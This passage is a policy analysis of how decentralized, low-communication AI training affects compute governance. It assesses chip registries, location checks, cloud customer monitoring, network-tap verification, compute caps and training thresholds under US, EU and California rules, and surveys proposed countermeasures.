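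- The Bitcoin network has equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which would have been enough for a frontier model in 2025.

Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that internet-based networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade. The Bitcoin comparison is the weaker one, because people buy mining equipment to earn money. An AI network would have to offer participants a similar return while competing with cloud companies for the same chips.

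None of these methods reduces the number of operations, and with many replicas they increase it. A 90-day run the size of GPT-4's, split among eight sites, would take about 13,200 H100 chips instead of 8,800 under Epoch AI's 1.5-fold compute penalty, and would cost about $150 million. Each site would have about 1,650 chips and draw about 2 megawatts before cooling.

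## The report's safeguards, tested against low-communication training

Sastry and colleagues propose no safeguard specifically for decentralized training. They do list five "guardrails", but these mainly protect against harm that compute governance itself could cause, such as surveillance, leaks of trade secrets and too much power in a few hands:

1. Exclude small-scale AI computing and chips that are not meant for AI.
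2. Use methods that preserve privacy.
3. Control compute only where a risk is serious enough to justify acting in advance.
4. Review the controlled technologies regularly.
5. Add legal safeguards, such as judicial review and public reports.

The first guardrail, which limits rules to AI chips for data centers, makes decentralized training harder to regulate. Sastry and colleagues estimate that these chips were under 1% of the high-end chips made in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so the rules leave nearly everyone else alone. But a volunteer network of gaming processors would use only exempt hardware. They accept this gap because they think covering all chips would do too much damage to privacy and economic growth.

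The report also makes three general proposals that apply to decentralized training. One is to review thresholds, lists of controlled technologies and methods for detecting violations at least once a year. As multi-site training improves, a regulator could lower the size at which owners must report a cluster. But each reduction would bring in more small operators, and repeated reductions would eventually conflict with the first guardrail.

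Another answer to training on consumer hardware is to rely more on tools beyond compute governance, such as testing a model's capabilities directly. But a regulator can only test models it knows about.

Their remaining safeguard is to use "governable" compute to build defenses against the threats that "ungovernable" compute makes possible, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Governments could subsidize computing for defensive uses, or require developers to release defensive tools openly if public money paid for the compute. This is the only one of the three safeguards that works even if nobody finds the hidden training run, but Pilz and colleagues warned that some threats may have no good defense.

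### Tracking chips

The report's more concrete proposals vary widely in how much they depend on training happening at a single large site. An international chip registry hardly depends on this. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger, and each chip would carry a unique identifier. Sastry and colleagues think unregistered production would be very difficult because advanced chips are so hard to make. The registry would record who owns chips, so a company that spread 10,000 chips across fifty buildings would still appear as the owner of 10,000. It would reveal less about a pool of many owners with a few chips each.

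The US Congress has been considering a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop chip smuggling to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Under the committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported chips. Either on-site audits or location signals would be enough. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive.

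In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the act would be part of a package of changes to the Senate's annual defense bill. Negotiations were still going on in mid-November, with a final text expected in December.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association disputed that tracking is feasible, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the act, said representatives of Nvidia, an association member, had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so the evidence is Foster's account.

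Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes how a location check could work. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance d from the server has an upper limit:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light and t is the time between challenge and reply. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, and using more servers can narrow the area. This may be enough to show that a chip has left the country, but probably not to identify the building it is in. To find the parts of a split training run, a regulator would also need ownership records and inspections. The Chip Security Act would not provide these for sites inside the United States, because it covers only exports.

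### Watching customers and workloads

Sastry and colleagues also want cloud companies to check who their large customers are and report heavy use of compute. A cloud company can add up what one customer rents across all its data centers, so splitting a run between them does not hide it. If the customer rents from several companies, each sees only part of the run. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring", a term that recalls splitting bank transactions to keep each below a reporting limit. They think cloud companies would struggle to detect it without sharing information. They also found in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was too slow to keep up with the risk.

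Workload monitoring is meant to show what chips are used for. Sastry and colleagues suggest checking network traffic patterns, since chips that serve customers need a constant internet connection, while training clusters usually read data stored on site. Low-communication training makes this sign less reliable, because each site in a split run also exchanges data with the outside. The report also has a more robust idea, which is that chips keep secure logs that developers could later show to inspectors. Developers could also prove how much compute a training run used and link the proof to the data centers that ran it. This would work for any number of sites if inspectors knew about all of them.

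Researchers have since worked out such checks in more detail. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system for rival countries that do not trust each other's chips:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data passing through a data center's cables and compute a short fingerprint of it. The inspecting country receives only the fingerprints.
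2. Later, the inspectors choose random samples, and the owner has to supply the original data, which must match the fingerprints.
3. Isolated computers repeat the calculations to check that the declared work really produces that data.

Cankaya wants a system that countries could add to existing hardware within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the hardware's cost and ideally less than 1%. The taps are cheapest on the connections between a data center and the outside world, where Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates they would cost under 0.01% of the data center's price. This placement suits low-communication training well, because the updates between sites have to pass through those connections.

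*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* develops the same idea into a limit on how much data can leave a site without a declared workload to explain it. Such a limit could work even against compressed updates. Each compressed update in the Covenant-72B run was still about 2 gigabytes, which would be hard to disguise as the output of another task if the limit were tight.

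All of this work is at an early stage. Cankaya's system is a working draft. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies a device for the outside connections, but the April 2026 version only estimates that a demonstration model would take a small engineering team a few months. Interest is growing, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on verifying AI systems in May. The designs also need guards, access controls and inspections at every facility, so they could reveal an undeclared run split among known data centers but would not find an undeclared data center.

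### Limits on chip-to-chip networking

Low-communication training most weakens the report's proposal for "compute caps". Under this proposal, chips would communicate at full speed within a pre-authorized group, but the hardware would drastically slow any connection to chips outside it. Owners could then buy any number of chips but could not combine them into a cluster large enough for frontier training.

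The cap works by making outside links slow, but DiLoCo was designed for slow ones. In the simulation by Charles and colleagues, it needed about 1/190 of the bandwidth of ordinary training. A regulator would have to tighten the cap by a similar factor to have the same effect, which would start to obstruct ordinary uses such as serving customers or moving data. Sastry and colleagues leave the right limit to further research and already worry about side effects on other workloads.

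Rahman is more optimistic about this kind of mechanism and writes that restricting fast communication to pre-authorized groups would directly block the exchanges that DiLoCo needs. It would do so only if the restriction also covered fairly slow communication. The size of the authorized group is a better point of control, because each replica still needs fast connections between its own chips and enough memory to hold the model. Kryś and colleagues similarly suggest that export controls could focus more on networking equipment inside each machine and on the speed of chips' memory.

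Low-communication training is less of a threat to the report's proposal for remote enforcement. A chip, wherever it was, would need a digital license that the regulator renews from time to time, and would slow down or stop without one. But Sastry and colleagues call such mechanisms "highly speculative" and warn that attackers could misuse a remote off-switch.

### Two kinds of threshold

Laws can set a threshold for the total operations used to train a model, or for the size of a cluster. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set both. In the table, the details of the order come from Sastry and colleagues, and those of the newer laws come from Rahman.

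| Rule | Threshold | Does it depend on the site? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, training | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | No | Revoked January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second, with links above 100 gigabits per second, in one data center | Yes | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | No | In force |
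| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | No | In force |

Developers above the European threshold must carry out safety evaluations and test their models for ways to misuse them. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents. It also forbids false statements about catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

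Splitting a training run does not change a developer's duties under the EU AI Act or SB 53, but it makes violations harder to notice. A threshold on cluster size is easier to check, because inspectors can find a building and count its chips, but it no longer applies once the owner divides the cluster into small enough parts.

Even when training took place at a single site, the executive order's cluster threshold could miss runs that exceeded its training threshold. The cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed. On the report's assumptions, some 43,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so a reportable run could have taken place in a data center below the cluster threshold. The order also directed the Commerce Department to require customer checks when cloud companies rented foreigners enough compute to train a 10²⁶-operation model. According to the report,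 this applied only if the training took place in a data center large enough to report. The requirement would therefore have missed a run split across several smaller ones.

### Whether splitting defeats the thresholds

Dean Ball argued against relying on thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay written after the 2024 veto of SB 1047, an earlier California bill. Part of his argument applies wherever a model is trained. Compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold eventually covers small companies, but raising it exempts equally capable models that need less compute. Ball notes that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with only 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on important tests. Models can also improve by using more compute on each answer, which a training threshold does not cover.

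With decentralized training, a published limit for customer checks also shows people how small to make each part of a run to avoid the checks. Ball worried mainly about "some other actor" doing this, rather than leading American companies. Ball also acknowledged that nobody knew whether such training could cross company boundaries, how many sites it could use, or whether it could mix different chips.

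Later work has removed some of these doubts. Covenant-72B pooled hardware from many owners, and Decoupled DiLoCo combined two generations of Google's chips. Ball made a good prediction in expecting progress because so many companies, universities and startups would benefit from it. But the argument about splitting is an argument against checks that look at one facility or one cloud company at a time. A threshold for total operations could still work if regulators had another way to learn the total.

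Heim and Pilz think regulators have another option. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they say such fears are overstated because only about a dozen companies own enough data centers for a frontier run, even one spread across many locations. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use, and could share those records to catch a customer who splits a run among several providers. According to the article, secret sites would still be large and would need new fiber-optic cables that are easy to notice.

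The argument about ownership is strong for frontier models. The argument about cables has become weaker, since Google's four-region run used no more bandwidth than existing connections between data centers can provide. Information sharing between cloud companies would help a great deal, but it is still only a proposal. The article also cautions that if reinforcement learning makes up more of a model's training, developers may no longer need the large facilities and cables that make a run easy to monitor. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, stressed how uncertain this was.

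Kryś and colleagues take a position between these two. Janet Egan, one of the three authors, also co-wrote the 2024 report. Like Heim and Pilz, the three expect frontier training to stay with the largest companies, which can quickly adopt any useful method that smaller groups invent. These companies can also more easily afford fast memory, which can account for nearly half the cost of an advanced chip. But Kryś and colleagues take the risks from community training more seriously than Heim and Pilz do.

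Anyone can download an open model, but running it for many users still takes specialized chips, usually in a data center that authorities can shut down. A fully peer-to-peer network could train and run models without such a data center, leaving authorities without that off-switch. Kryś and colleagues want faster work on customer checks, workload monitoring and mechanisms built into chips. They also see benefits in community training, such as access to private data that never leaves its owner and less concentration of power. If community training stays far behind the frontier and good defenses exist, they think governments may not need to intervene. The report similarly proposes using governable compute to build defenses.

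### Countermeasures

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes from a simulation that extrapolates well beyond published experiments that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed every existing training-compute threshold with clusters too small for any proposed reporting rule, though at a much higher cost. Rahman recommends several countermeasures:

- *A chip registry with location verification* is the strongest of them, because split training needs more chips in total than training in one place. Many chips already in use cannot support location checks, however, so this gap would last until owners retire them.
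- *Whistleblower programs* would reward people for reporting illegal training. A run spread over hundreds of sites needs many workers to install and maintain it, and any of them could report it. The Senate has passed a similar program for illegal chip exports, as Senator Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) announced in May.
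- *A memory threshold for clusters* would supplement the usual one for processing speed. Memory limits the size of the model that a site can hold, so this would make evasion more expensive but not impossible.
- *Challenge inspections* take place at short notice. The United States and Russia carried out 18 a year at each other's nuclear facilities under an agreement that Rahman cites as a precedent. Finding even one site could expose the rest of a training run.
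- *Financial and other intelligence work* could reveal large purchases of chips that nobody has declared.

Rahman advises against limiting internet speeds because it would place an extreme burden on the public, and considers monitoring internet traffic too easy to evade. The recommended measures work better against some actors than others. Whistleblower programs, for example, get a high rating against private groups but a low one against states, because one country's program cannot easily reach or protect people working on another government's secret project.
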